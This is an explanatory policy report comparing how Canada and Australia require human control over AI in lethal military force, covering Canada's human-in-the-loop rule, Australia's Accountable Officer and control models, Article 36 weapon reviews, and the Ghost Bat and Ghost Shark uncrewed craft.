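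Accountability is also the weaker reason for keeping a person in the loop. Leah West, the law professor and former officer, told Reevely that people remain responsible even when an AI system directs everything about an attack, because they gave it the freedom to do so, and that not knowing how the system works is no excuse. If she is right, Canada could also hold a commander to account for a drone that searches for its own targets. The stronger reason for the rule would then be that a person can catch a mistake before the strike, which supports a demanding version of the rule.

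The CDA Institute (2026), a Canadian defence think tank, held a workshop on autonomous systems in December 2025 with money from the Department of National Defence. Topics included ethical concerns about lethal force without human involvement, obstacles to buying equipment, and the risk of falling behind. By June 2026, the department's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026) listed "clear policy direction" among Canada's strengths in defence AI.

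### From a principle to an order

The Department of National Defence's 2024 strategy was supposed to lead to more detailed rules. Its chapter on ethics, *Line of Effort 3*, promises AI ethics principles, operating practices and a risk framework covering each system from design to retirement. The framework is meant to ensure "human involvement appropriate to the risk and impact involved". The strategy also promises a separate implementation directive with responsibilities and timelines.

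The department has set up the AI Centre that was to lead the work on ethics, but in his September 2024 speech the minister still described a framework for responsible military AI as something Canada was committed to developing. It is unclear whether the Centre has finished the framework or the ethics principles since then. The department may hold internal versions it hasn't made public.

Even a finished framework might not answer the targeting question. The department intends to align it with the federal government's rules on automated decisions and to consider risks to people's rights, health, well-being and economic interests. Those considerations suit software that assesses benefits claims, but an officer planning a strike has to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage under the laws of war. The strategy says that some defence uses may fall outside the policies of the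 Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. Where no policy exists, it directs the heads of the defence branches to develop guidance together.

The Department of National Defence also says that new AI must comply with existing military instruments. It names the targeting cycle and the rules of engagement, but not the legal review of new weapons. Canada must still conduct that review, because the same passage requires compliance with international law and Article 36 binds the country.

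Each instrument could contain part of the human-in-the-loop rule. If the Army wanted to buy the homing drone, lawyers would first review whether the Army could lawfully use it. Article 36 does not specifically require a human in the loop, so the drone could pass the review and still break the AI strategy. Someone would have to check the drone against the strategy separately or write the rule into the purchase requirements.

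Once the Army owned the drone, the Army's targeting procedures could require a named officer to approve each vehicle as a target. That would settle who selects the target, but not what the drone does if it loses the vehicle behind a building. To cover that, the rules of engagement could forbid operators to launch when other traffic is near, or to switch on any mode that lets the drone look for a new target. The rule would have the most practical force there, because operators must obey such orders. However, armed forces usually keep their rules of engagement secret, so the public would not know whether Canada had included it.

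Two outside bodies, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, handle classified material, and either could ask to see how the forces have turned the sentence into orders. The department commits to responding to guidance from both.

Suppliers offer a less certain check. Reevely asked the Canadian AI company Cohere, which is seeking defence work, whether it would insist on contract terms to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons. Its spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company works with allied governments that have established legal and oversight systems. If suppliers rely on the government's rules, those rules have to be specific enough to follow.

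Under the strategy, Canadian forces are expected to use AI and AI-produced information from their partners, and operational authorities are asked to ensure that both are consistent with Canadian law and policies. A Canadian officer who approves a target proposed by American software is in the loop in the usual sense. But if a Canadian aircraft finds a vehicle and passes its position to an allied weapon that attacks without anyone's approval, Canada has contributed to an attack that the rule would not allow it to carry out itself. The sentence does not make clear whether that contribution breaks the rule.

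### The case for a definition

The 2024 sentence resolves one of Project Ploughshares' complaints about the 2017 policy, because the word "always" no longer leaves room for a lethal AI application in which no human involvement is appropriate. The other complaint applies almost unchanged to the new wording. Donovan's red line had the same weakness, because commanders who all accept it may each understand it differently.

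The department's own chapter on ethics supports the critics. According to the chapter, many organisations have written AI ethics principles, but most have "failed to communicate how to put them into ...", and people who design and deliver AI systems need clear steps to follow. The sentence on lethal force contains no such steps. A project manager can learn from it that a person must be involved, but not whether pressing a button before launch is enough.

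There are reasons to leave a term undefined. A definition that suits a drone over a town may suit a torpedo badly, and technology may change faster than the department can rewrite its policies. An enemy would also learn from a precise public rule which Canadian weapons stop working when their links are jammed. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin urges Canada to back a binding treaty but calls its ambiguity in diplomacy "understandable".

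These reasons support a flexible definition more than they support having no definition. The American directive allows the level of human judgement to vary but still distinguishes targets selected by a person from targets selected by the weapon. Canada could adopt a similar distinction without publishing how any particular weapon behaves when it loses its link. Sadiku's statement seems to be the closest the department has come to an official reply. In it, Sadiku explains why human involvement is valuable but does not define it.

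### The drones Canada is buying

The 2024 defence policy lists 11 SkyGuardians among the aircraft that Canada is acquiring or upgrading. SkyGuardian is General Atomics' name for the MQ-9B, the large armed drone that Canada has ordered. A crew on the ground controls it, and in a normal strike the crew picks the target and launches the weapon, so there is no attack unless the crew acts. The 2017 promise applies to the drone because it can use lethal force, and normal operation easily meets that promise.

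The AI rule applies once AI plays a part in the strike. This could realistically happen, since the strategy lists surveillance by remotely piloted systems as an example of AI use. If software scanned the SkyGuardian's video and marked vehicles for attack, the aircraft would work like the approval drone, and a crew that made the final choice would satisfy the rule. An update that let the aircraft attack on its own after losing its link would clearly break the rule. A missile that guides itself after launch falls between these cases, like the homing drone.

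The military is acquiring smaller drones through a faster process. The Army launched a programme called Minerva in about October 2025 to increase its use of drones quickly, and the Army's commander, Lieutenant-General Michael Wright, has said he wants to "flood" the land forces with them. According to *As drones reshape war around the world* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the military normally starts a purchase by listing its requirements, but Minerva sets companies a task and helps pay for prototypes, which soldiers will test until about the summer or autumn of 2027. One 15-month challenge, for an Arctic surveillance drone, offers up to C$500,000.

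Most of the Minerva drones in that report are unarmed, including surveillance drones for the Canadian Rangers, who patrol remote areas, and air and ground vehicles that carry supplies. The Army is also looking for a cheap targeting drone to help artillery crews hit targets they cannot see. It would do the job of a soldier with binoculars and a laser rangefinder. Lieutenant-Colonel Jonathan Penney, who coordinates the programme, said that if an enemy shot it down, "we'll just send up another one".

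Whether the policy covers the targeting drone depends on what counts as an "application". The drone carries no weapon, so under the American and Red Cross definitions it would not be an autonomous weapon by itself. If a soldier studies its video and picks the target, AI may play no part in the attack. If its software finds a vehicle and sends the coordinates to the guns, it is probably an AI application involving lethal force, and the human in the loop would be whoever decides to fire. That person might be several kilometres away with only the coordinates, whereas the soldier with binoculars saw the target.

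The forces have also asked companies for a system to defend military sites across Canada against drones. The strategy does not specify whether "lethal force" means a weapon able to kill or an attack aimed at people, so it is unclear whether this system could fire automatically without breaking the rule. Destroying a drone with no one aboard kills nobody directly, which suggests that it could. But falling debris can kill people, and so can firing on a light aircraft that a sensor has mistaken for a drone.

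Through a second, larger channel, the department awarded C$50 million in contracts in September 2026 for thousands of uncrewed systems, most of them due by September 2027, according to Shephard's *Canada's new military drone marketplace targets rapid acquisition pipeline*. The government has promised to expand the forces' uncrewed systems tenfold, but the department could not tell Shephard when it would reach that target. It has not settled the mix of types either, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the new drones will carry weapons.

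Buying drones this way makes it more important to settle the rule early. Lieutenant-General Darcy Molstad, who oversees drone integration across the forces, told The Canadian Press that the military has to treat them as "almost like an expendable commodity". Armed forces keep a large aircraft for decades, so they have time to write detailed procedures for it. They may replace a cheap drone within months or change its behaviour with a software update, and the AI strategy encourages frequent upgrades. An update that adds automatic homing could allow a drone that an operator used to steer to complete an attack on its own.

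Minerva's use of prototypes gives the Army a chance to deal with this before it places large orders. In October 2026, the Army expected to finish within three to four months a new list of drones to design and buy, including one for breaching obstacles such as minefields. If it adds a strike drone, it could borrow the American requirement that a weapon that cannot complete its attack as intended must break off or seek its operator's input. Soldiers could test whether the prototype does so when its link is jammed.

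## What Australia's defence policy requires

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (copyright 2025, published March 2026) requires a named official to answer for each AI system, and leaves that official to ensure that people control the system in a suitable way. Commentators often say that Australia, like Canada, requires a human in the loop whenever AI plays a part in lethal force, but the policy mentions a human in the loop only once, in brackets, in a list of examples.

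Some of the confusion may come from the Parliament of Australia committee that took evidence on the subject in 2024. It loosely defined autonomous weapons as weapons that need a person in or on the loop, and a reader who saw only that definition could easily mistake it for a rule.

### The three requirements

The March 2026 policy applies to AI in office software as well as weapons, at every stage from research to disposal. It covers the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber operations, follows its own ethical framework instead.

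The department uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which an AI system "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A ship's gun that follows fixed instructions may not infer anything, so it could fall outside the policy, as it may fall outside Canada's rule. It would still need a legal review, as all new weapons do.

Defence's use of AI has to meet three requirements: lawfulness, adherence to "values-based principles", and proportionate controls.

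Lawfulness means complying with Australian law, the laws of war and human rights law throughout a system's life. For weapons, staff must ask lawyers as early as possible whether and at what stages an Article 36 review is necessary. This part of the policy also contains its strongest sentence about people, which calls human judgement and accountability "central to lawful, legitimate and responsible use of AI". The sentence doesn't specify when anyone must exercise that judgement. An engineer setting the limits of a target profile exercises judgement, as does a commander choosing where to launch the drone.

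The values-based principles concern accountability, bias and harm, explainability, effects on people, and reliability. Neither the "human-centric" nor the "explainable" principle is a human-in-the-loop rule, though both sound close to one. The "human-centric" principle requires staff to consider how a technology will affect people, not who controls it. The "explainable" principle requires that people be able to trace how inputs lead to outputs, and that the technology "meaningfully accommodate human-machine interactions". A weapon that never waits for approval could satisfy both if its designers had studied the danger to civilians and given the operator a clear display. The Australian wording on tracing is firmer than that of the Canadian strategy, which says decisions should be explainable "where possible".

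Proportionate controls match the likely and potential consequences of using a system, including unintended ones, so a program that schedules truck repairs should need lighter controls than one that ranks targets. These controls include testing, training, reporting and reviews after an incident. Canada's strategy also adjusts human involvement to the risk, but it makes an exception for lethal force. The Australian policy has no such exception and sets no level of risk above which human approval becomes compulsory.

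### The Accountable Officer

Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable Defence official who answers for its "actions, outcomes and decisions". Nobody can transfer this accountability to a machine. Another official can take it over when the capability moves to a new stage of its life, for example from purchase into service, but Defence must document the transfer.

Before a handover, the outgoing officer must document and accept the technology's risks, limits and controls, and communicate them to the successor. The successor must also learn how the control model works and where it falls short. For example, if testers found that a drone confused ambulances with troop carriers in heavy rain, the outgoing officer should tell the successor.

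The policy's examples of posts an Accountable Officer might hold are capability manager, capability sponsor and design authority. The holders of these posts oversee equipment and may be far from any particular strike. Accountable Officers can delegate authority down the chain of command if they document it, but they remain accountable. Everyone else involved also answers for their own contribution. If a drone that was unreliable in rain hit an ambulance in wet weather, an inquiry could therefore ask the Accountable Officer why the drone was in service with that weakness, and ask the commander why it was launched in those conditions.

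This arrangement makes it harder for any of these people to blame someone else, but it does not guarantee that any of them looked at the target before the attack.

### Choosing a control model

A control model describes how a person and an AI system interact and "how human control is enacted throughout a system's operations". It also covers how the system works with other machines. The department introduces its list of models with the words "Examples may include", so the list is neither complete nor compulsory. The examples are:

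- direct human oversight and supervision, which the department also calls "Human-In-The-Loop/Human-On-The-Loop"
- human-machine teaming
- machine-machine teaming

Only the first of the two loops makes a weapon wait for approval, but the policy puts both under one heading, separated by a slash, and states no preference between them. It also does not define machine-machine teaming, which need not involve a person.

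Because the policy covers all military AI, this list is weak evidence that the department wants weapons to choose targets alone. Two programs that exchange data about spare parts could be a machine-machine team. But the policy doesn't reserve any model for weapons or rule out using any model for them. A technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations guide the choice, and the Accountable Officer must ensure that the model is appropriate and that users' training matches the risk.

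Suppose the Australian Army wanted to buy the searching drone, which attacks any vehicle that matches its target profile. Lawyers would review it and might approve it only for areas without civilian traffic. Testers would measure how often it mistook a civilian van for a troop carrier. The Accountable Officer would then document the remaining risks and choose a control model. A cautious officer might require an operator to approve every strike. Another might accept a supervisor who can abort a strike or, over empty desert, no supervision after launch. Each choice could comply with the policy if the legal review allowed it and the officer could show that it suited the risk. Under the most likely reading of Canada's rule, only the version that waits for an operator's approval would comply.

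The Australian Department of Defence's short public summary of the policy has the same emphasis. In it, the department promises to "preserve individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes" and does not mention a human in the loop.

### The ADF's concept and the Army's strategy

Another Australian text could contain a firmer rule, but its force would depend on the type of text. An older edition of the Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14—Targeting* says that policy, in the form of Defence Instructions, is prescriptive and has legal standing. Doctrine has no legal standing, but gives authoritative guidance that commanders can adapt to the situation. The March 2026 policy often uses the word "must", but it is unclear whether the department has also put it into a Defence Instruction.

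The joint concept for robotic and autonomous systems, which the Australian Defence Force approved in November 2020, is more explicit about who chooses the degree of control: "human commanders will determine the level of human control" over these systems. Commanders can choose full human control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or "human starts the loop", in which a person sets the limits and starts the machine, which then operates without further human involvement.

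The concept does not bar weapons from the last level. It predicts that Australia will need systems for "a broad range of roles, including the employment of lethal effects". It also expects some capabilities to make decisions "at machine speed", because people will not have time to weigh their options against hypersonic weapons. In its worked example, however, an imaginary aircraft finds targets and prepares its weapons, then waits for a person to confirm the attack. If it loses its link, it does not attack. This keeps a human fully in the loop, but the example only illustrates what a commander could choose.

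The firmest principle in Australia's defence policy separates command from control. Command means deciding what the force should accomplish and is a human function, while control means determining how to accomplish it and can belong to people, machines or both. A commander who orders drones to stop supply trucks from reaching a town has exercised command, even if the drones choose which trucks to stop. A promise that humans will always be in command is therefore much weaker than a promise that a human will approve each attack.

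The concept is a low-ranking document. Its foreword describes it as a guide to buying equipment, using forces and training people, and joint concepts exist partly to test theoretical models. It gives the choice of control to the mission commander, while the 2026 policy makes the Accountable Officer responsible for it. The two are compatible if the officer sets outer limits and the commander chooses within them, but neither text sets out that division.

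The Australian Army's 2022 robotics strategy applies only to the Army. *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, an article from the Army's research centre, quotes the strategy's forecast that AI will "alert, communicate, and suggest courses of action to dismounted soldiers". The forecast describes software that advises soldiers and sets no limit on weapons. The Army's four levels of autonomy sort machines by type but do not limit how autonomous an armed machine may be.

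### The "system of control"

Australia gave other governments its fullest account of human control in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Defence later used nearly the same phrase, "system of controls", in evidence to parliament.

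In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Lauren Sanders (2024), a legal researcher who served for decades in the Australian Army, describes Australia's system for controlling the use of force as having nine stages. It begins with the government's strategic priorities and runs through testing, legal review, rules of engagement and targeting directives. Evaluation after the action feeds lessons back into every stage. Sanders uses the example of a rifle to show that the soldier who fires it is only one of the people who control the use of force. Long before the soldier fires, the government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked that it works as expected, and lawyers have confirmed that its performance meets the legal standards. Instructors have trained the soldier, and commanders have issued orders on when to shoot.

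On this view, humans do not have to exercise control at the moment of attack. Sanders concludes that a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, given the right design and limits on deployment. Australia's best-developed theory of human control therefore suggests that a human-in-the-loop rule is not needed.

One weakness of the rifle comparison is that a soldier still looks at the target and can decline to fire. The searching drone has every other layer of control but lacks this one. Designers can partly replace it by programming the drone not to strike when it cannot properly assess the situation, one of the measures Sanders describes. This works better at sea than in a town, where the military value of a strike and the danger to civilians can change within minutes.

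Sanders identifies two further risks. Because the system mostly describes what a modern military already does, officials could adopt it without thinking seriously about autonomy. And when control is spread over many stages, everyone may assume that somebody else is checking whether an attack is legal. The 2026 policy addresses the second risk directly with its Accountable Officers and documented handovers. It also contains the responsible-AI principles that, as Sanders noted in 2024, Australia had yet to publish. But it does not specify which legal judgements a machine may make and which need a person in real time. Sanders regards deciding this as the main unfinished work.

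The 2019 paper was a submission to a diplomatic meeting. It explained Australian practice to other states and contained no orders for Australian forces.

### Ministers, officials and the defence strategy

Australia's firmest wording comes from the foreign minister, Penny Wong. In her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025), she said that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". She had warned shortly before about AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems. Her wording is as strict as Canada's, which uses "always".

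A speech cannot bind a commander, however, and the policy released six months later has no equivalent sentence. The speech also doesn't make clear which decision counts as the one of life and death. Someone who launched the searching drone over a road could claim to have made that decision at launch, much as the Red Cross insists that people, not machines, decide to use such weapons, but a critic would answer that the drone chose whom to kill.

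Other official statements are milder. Before the 2019 talks, Australia's Permanent Mission in Geneva argued in its statement *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". This is a claim about what armed forces would want, and it is consistent with using a supervised drone, or even an unsupervised one that behaves predictably. Australia's summary of its views in the UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists "Human involvement and control" among its legal considerations but does not set a standard for it.

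*Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (Australian Government, 2025) deals mainly with military AI other than autonomous weapons. It describes technical, legal and doctrinal "multi-layered control measures" and refers to AI "applied appropriately in concert with human judgement". By August 2026 officials were still stressing accountability. *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) introduces an interview in which the department's chief data officer and its AI strategist discuss how to keep commanders "accountable for outcomes".

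The 2026 National Defence Strategy is a more authoritative guide than any of these statements to what Australia will buy. It commits about A$425 billion to military capability by 2035–36 and describes AI as a force multiplier, according to The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026). The related investment programme sets aside A$12–15 billion for uncrewed systems. The article, from the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), urges the government to take a clear position on the limits of AI in defence decisions, which suggests that the strategy does not take one.

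### Article 36 reviews and the parliamentary inquiry

Because Australia does not require human approval, much depends on the Article 36 review, the legal check of a new weapon. Defence told the parliamentary committee that it reviews "new and materially modified" weapons before buying and using them. It promised not to deploy any weapon it could not use lawfully.

Under the Australian Defence Force concept, reviewers weigh the public interest, basic humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" as well as specific legal bans. In theory, a reviewer could therefore object to a machine that kills people without anyone's approval, even if it hit only lawful targets. It is unclear whether any Australian reviewer has done so.

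Australia is more open about how it conducts legal reviews of weapons than about what those reviews find. The Australian Government reports that it has hosted three annual expert workshops on legal reviews since 2023, in Sydney and Geneva, and has contributed to a UN website where states share their practices.

The Australian Human Rights Commission considers the process too weak. The reviews are internal and depend on the state's good faith. The commission wants stronger investigation and reporting, including a new expert procedure to advise the UN Human Rights Council on military technology. Each review may contain test data that would help an enemy evade the weapon, which is a good reason to keep parts of the review secret. But the department could publish how many weapons it reviewed in a year, or which general conditions it imposed, without revealing how any weapon works.

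Another difficulty is deciding when to review a weapon. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accept that a single review late in the purchase can suit a traditional weapon, but warn that the review of an autonomous one may need constant revision throughout the weapon's life. The 2026 policy allows repeated reviews "as required" but doesn't specify what would make one necessary. A 2026 article on The Cove proposes a published trigger for targeting software, so that reviewers would look again when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. The department's phrase "materially modified" could already cover such changes, but an official would first have to judge the update material.

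In its evidence to the inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report, the commission called for more than the reviews. It argued that AI cannot comply with the rule of proportionality because it cannot understand the value of human life, and so cannot weigh that value against military advantage. It wanted an "informed human in the loop" who would actively scrutinise the system's output, and a ban on lethal technology that cannot work that way. It also feared a "responsibility vacuum" in which no individual would be held accountable for an unlawful attack.

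Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the committee that the existing laws of war are a "sufficient foundational basis", though many of the rules may need fresh interpretation. He conceded part of the commission's point about responsibility. Criminal liability requires a person who acted with intent and knowledge, and there may be no such person when a machine picks the target. He said the state that chose to use the system would still be responsible.

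The committee agreed with Liivoja. It found that existing law, particularly Article 36, can adequately regulate AI in weapons, and that state responsibility would cover any gap in individual responsibility. It strongly urged Defence to keep meeting its Article 36 duties. It added that Defence would need to test these systems before they enter service, design them to reduce automation bias, and train people to understand the systems' limits.

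The committee's conclusions do not call for a human in the loop, although several witnesses had asked for something close to one. ASPI wanted people in or on the loop for lethal capabilities, and RAND Australia took a similar position. The conclusions also do not answer the complaint about secrecy, because even if a law is adequate, outsiders may have no way to tell whether a government follows it. State responsibility is also a limited remedy, because it makes Australia answerable as a country without identifying who made the mistake.

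The department introduced the role of Accountable Officer two years after the hearings. The role narrows this last gap by giving investigators a named person to start with. It does not close the gap in criminal responsibility that Liivoja described, because an officer who approved a reasonable control model in good faith may have neither intended to harm civilians nor known that the drone would do so.

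### Criticism of the 2026 policy

The article on The Cove calls the policy "the right policy" but objects that it "does not yet define the operational standard". It gives the example of a commander who has ninety seconds to accept or reject a target that an ally's software has proposed. The policy requires the commander to act lawfully and accept accountability, but does not specify how much checking is enough.

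Among Australia's partners, the United States calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Cove reports that Australia has not chosen among these phrases in published doctrine, so in a coalition its commanders in practice work to whatever standard the partner has built into its targeting tool. Because all three phrases rely on the word "appropriate", adopting one would not by itself give a commander much more guidance than "an appropriate control model" does.

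The Cove article proposes a more concrete remedy, in which Defence would publish a grid with a procedure for each combination of targeting phase, operational speed and AI task. One procedure might cover software that recommends a target during a planned strike, and another might cover software that recommends and then attacks a target that has just appeared. The article leaves Defence to write the procedures and says they belong naturally in the ADF's doctrine on targeting and on the law of armed conflict.

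The June 2026 article in The Strategist warns about speed and proposes points at which software must stop and wait for a person during a crisis, along with a way to audit important decisions that people made with AI's help. Its legal argument is partly mistaken, because it bases a duty of human judgement in targeting on Article 36, which covers the review of weapons. Other rules set the duties of people who plan and carry out attacks. The article is still right on the practical point that a person who only confirms a machine's recommendation can satisfy the policy's demand for accountability.

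Other critics find the policy too strict. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) defends electronic warfare systems that learn in the field how to jam unfamiliar signals. Its author's company works on such systems. The article argues that nobody can trace inputs to outputs through a model with billions of parameters, so the policy's traceability requirement is "unachievable in practice". It adds that officials who are personally accountable will avoid systems they cannot fully predict. It proposes judging officials instead by how well they tested and supervised a system, much as armies judge soldiers by whether they acted reasonably.

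The author has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable for a jammer whose effects are reversible. If traceability does rule out learning systems, the policy may restrict autonomous lethal weapons more than its passage on control models suggests, because an officer could not field a drone whose choice of targets nobody can trace. The author accepts the strict standard for AI that takes part in lethal strikes.

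The complaints conflict partly because one policy governs jammers, repair schedules and missiles alike. *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, based on research finished in late 2024, had already recommended that Defence govern warfighting AI separately from office AI, or at least treat the two differently within a shared framework. The 2026 policy has a short passage on legal reviews of weapons, but applies the same principles and choice of control models to everything. A separate chapter on lethal force could set a minimum human role in its use and ease the tracing requirement for systems that do no lasting harm.

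### Australia and Canada compared

| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | AI applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop" | The Accountable Officer must ensure "an appropriate control model" |
| Rank | A guiding principle in a 2024 defence strategy | A departmental policy published in 2026 |
| Scope | Uses of AI that involve lethal force | All AI in Defence, apart from the Australian Signals Directorate |
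| Who decides the form of control | The strategy decides it for lethal force, but leaves the phrase undefined | The Accountable Officer decides for each system |

Australia's policy is more specific than Canada's about people's responsibilities, though Canada's wording is stricter about the attack itself. Australia requires an identifiable official for each system and a documented handover, and its policy includes an explicit instruction to seek advice on Article 36. Canada's sentence on lethal force does not identify a responsible official. Neither text is an act of parliament, so either government could replace its own without a vote.

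The homing drone remains a hard case in both countries. In Canada, whether the policy permits it depends on whether choosing the target before the final run is enough to keep a human in the loop. In Australia, it depends on whether an officer considers that arrangement appropriate, and two officers could decide differently about similar drones.

The two governments have cooperated in diplomacy despite this difference. *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, records a joint statement that an Australian diplomat delivered for 21 countries, including Canada. The difference could matter more in a joint operation, where an Australian drone under supervision might be allowed to attack a vehicle while a Canadian drone beside it still needed a person's approval.

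## How Australia classifies the Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark

Australia's policy lets an official choose the control model, so the best evidence of what Australia accepts is how its forces control particular craft. Two of the newest, the MQ-28A Ghost Bat jet and the Ghost Shark submarine, are uncrewed and can steer themselves and carry weapons. The air force calls the Ghost Bat semi-autonomous, and a person authorised the shot in both of its reported weapon tests. Ministers call the Ghost Shark autonomous but do not appear to have said who would approve an attack by one.

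### What the Ghost Bat does by itself

Boeing's Australian branch designed the Ghost Bat to fly alongside crewed aircraft, such as F-35 fighters and the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. The air force can fit different sensors in the Ghost Bat's nose and arm it with missiles. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, wants an adversary who spots one to be unsure whether it is there to watch or to fight, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), a transcript dated 9 December.

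Software does most of the Ghost Bat's flying. Janes reported on a trial in June 2025 in which one operator aboard a Wedgetail controlled two Ghost Bats and a third, simulated one. One person could not steer three jets by hand at once, so the operator gives each aircraft a task, and its software flies it where it needs to go, keeps it in position and runs the sensors.

Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan, the air force's head of capability, told the Parliament of Australia committee in November 2025 that "we would call [the Ghost Bat] semi-autonomous" because "we always have a person in control of it". By then, the aircraft had flown about 170 hours in more than 100 flights and had "proved that it can move autonomously under control". A person can control it from a ground station or another aircraft.

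Ten weeks earlier, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025), Conroy had called the Ghost Bat "an autonomous aerial vehicle". He said it was "more than a drone" because an operator typically pilots a drone constantly. The two men did not disagree about how the jet works, but neither description establishes who picks its targets, and the weapon tests are more informative on that point.

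### Who authorised the shots

On 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat shot down a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera Test Range in South Australia. Boeing (2025) described the sequence. A Ghost Bat, a Wedgetail and a Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places. Once they were airborne, an operator in the Wedgetail took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, which meant overseeing its safety and the attack. The Super Hornet, flying in formation with the Ghost Bat, identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. After the Ghost Bat adjusted its position, the Wedgetail operator authorised the attack, and the Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120, the air force's standard medium-range air-to-air missile.

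Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the air force, gave a matching account the next day. Neither he nor Boeing made clear which aircraft detected the drone first, or how much of the identification the Super Hornet's crew did. Public information about the test is limited (Defense-Aerospace, 2025).

Boeing called this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but under the American directive it was semi-autonomous because the Ghost Bat attacked a target that people had selected. The Ghost Bat worked much like the approval drone in the earlier example, except that a crewed aircraft had identified and tracked the target. The AIM-120 guides itself with its own radar at the end of its flight, but it does the same when a fighter pilot fires it.

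The Wedgetail crew needed only four commands to control the shot, according to Flying's *Boeing Australia Details New Features for Ghost Bat*. The number of commands is a poor measure of human control. A single command that approves a particular target is enough to keep a human in the loop, whereas no number of steering commands is enough if the software then chooses what to shoot.

Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the second test, in which a Ghost Bat took off and flew autonomously, moved to a good release point and dropped a small guided bomb on a designated ground target. It did so after a Boeing operator in a ground control station gave permission. A Boeing executive said such aircraft can take on new missions while "keeping humans firmly in control".

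The person in control that day worked for the manufacturer, which may be normal in a trial. The test therefore showed that the aircraft can wait for permission, but not that the air force has decided who should give it in a war. The bomb also increases the danger to civilians, who are much more likely to be near a target on the ground than near a military aircraft in flight. The label "semi-autonomous" covers both tests despite this difference in risk.

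### The Ghost Bat fleet

The day after the missile test, the government announced about A$1.4 billion for six operational Block 2 aircraft and a prototype of an improved Block 3, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). It had already invested about A$1 billion. The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat now flying over the Pacific from U.S. Navy base* reports that the air force has received eight pre-production aircraft and that Boeing is building nine Block 2s in all. Conroy expected the first by the end of 2026. *Australia prepares for next batch of 'Ghost Bat' warplane buddy drones* (Arthur, 2026) reports that the air force was on track to have ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028.

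Block 3 should be substantially larger and fly farther, with an internal bay for one AIM-120 or two small bombs. The government hopes to cut the price of a Ghost Bat to a tenth of that of a crewed combat aircraft, and aims to have at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed one. At that ratio, operators would routinely have to manage several armed jets at once, as the Wedgetail operator did in the June trial.

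### The air force's five levels

A week after the missile test, the air force's air power website published the paper *Beyond the buzzwords* (Joyce, 2025), which reserves "automation" for machines that follow a script and "autonomy" for machines that work out for themselves how to reach a goal. By these definitions, most of today's drones are highly automated. The paper places the Ghost Bat below the top of a five-level scale, which it credits to an international group of aviation regulators.

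Joyce describes only the top two levels. Level 4 is semi-autonomy. At level 5, full autonomy, a system "independently determines its flight path, target selection, and engagement". Moving from level 4 to level 5 removes the human from the decision-making loop entirely. Regan Ho's 2021 essay on The Forge, a website that Defence hosts, uses a similar scale from 0 to 5, which suggests what the lower levels may involve. At "partial automation", a machine does set tasks, such as flying between waypoints, but depends on human approval. At "conditional automation", it acts alone within limits a person has set, as a ship's defence gun does. High and full automation are the levels above that.

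Joyce calls the Ghost Bat a "human-on-the-loop" system because a human mission commander directs the team. But in both tests it waited for permission to attack, which by the usual meaning puts a human *in* the loop. Both descriptions can be true of one flight, because the operator supervises the flying and can step in (on the loop) but has to approve the shot (in the loop). A single label for the whole aircraft hides this difference, and the attack is the part that matters for a rule about lethal force.

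Level 5 also requires three abilities together. A Ghost Bat that followed a route drawn by a person but chose its own targets would fall short of level 5 as the paper defines it, because it would not have set its own flight path. Under the American directive, it would already be an autonomous weapon. The paper's forecast that fully autonomous combat aircraft will probably arrive in the 2040s therefore doesn't tell us much about when a combat aircraft might first attack without approval.

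Joyce says that the Ghost Bat cannot yet make lethal decisions independently. Making them well would be hard, but a simple, crude program could select and attack targets by itself if it fired at every aircraft in a given area that failed to transmit a friendly signal. For that kind of weapon, the legal and ethical obstacles that the paper lists seem more important than the technical ones.

### A submarine that cannot count on a link

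The Ghost Bat can wait for a person to give it permission by radio, but the Ghost Shark often won't have a radio link because it spends its missions underwater.

Anduril Australia, the local arm of an American defence company, builds the Ghost Shark submarine. The Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), a transcript dated 10 September, records the announcement of a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract for "dozens" of them, though the exact number is secret. Ministers said the submarine can gather intelligence and strike at "extremely long distances", and that the navy can launch it from ships or shore. The first production boat was due in January 2026.

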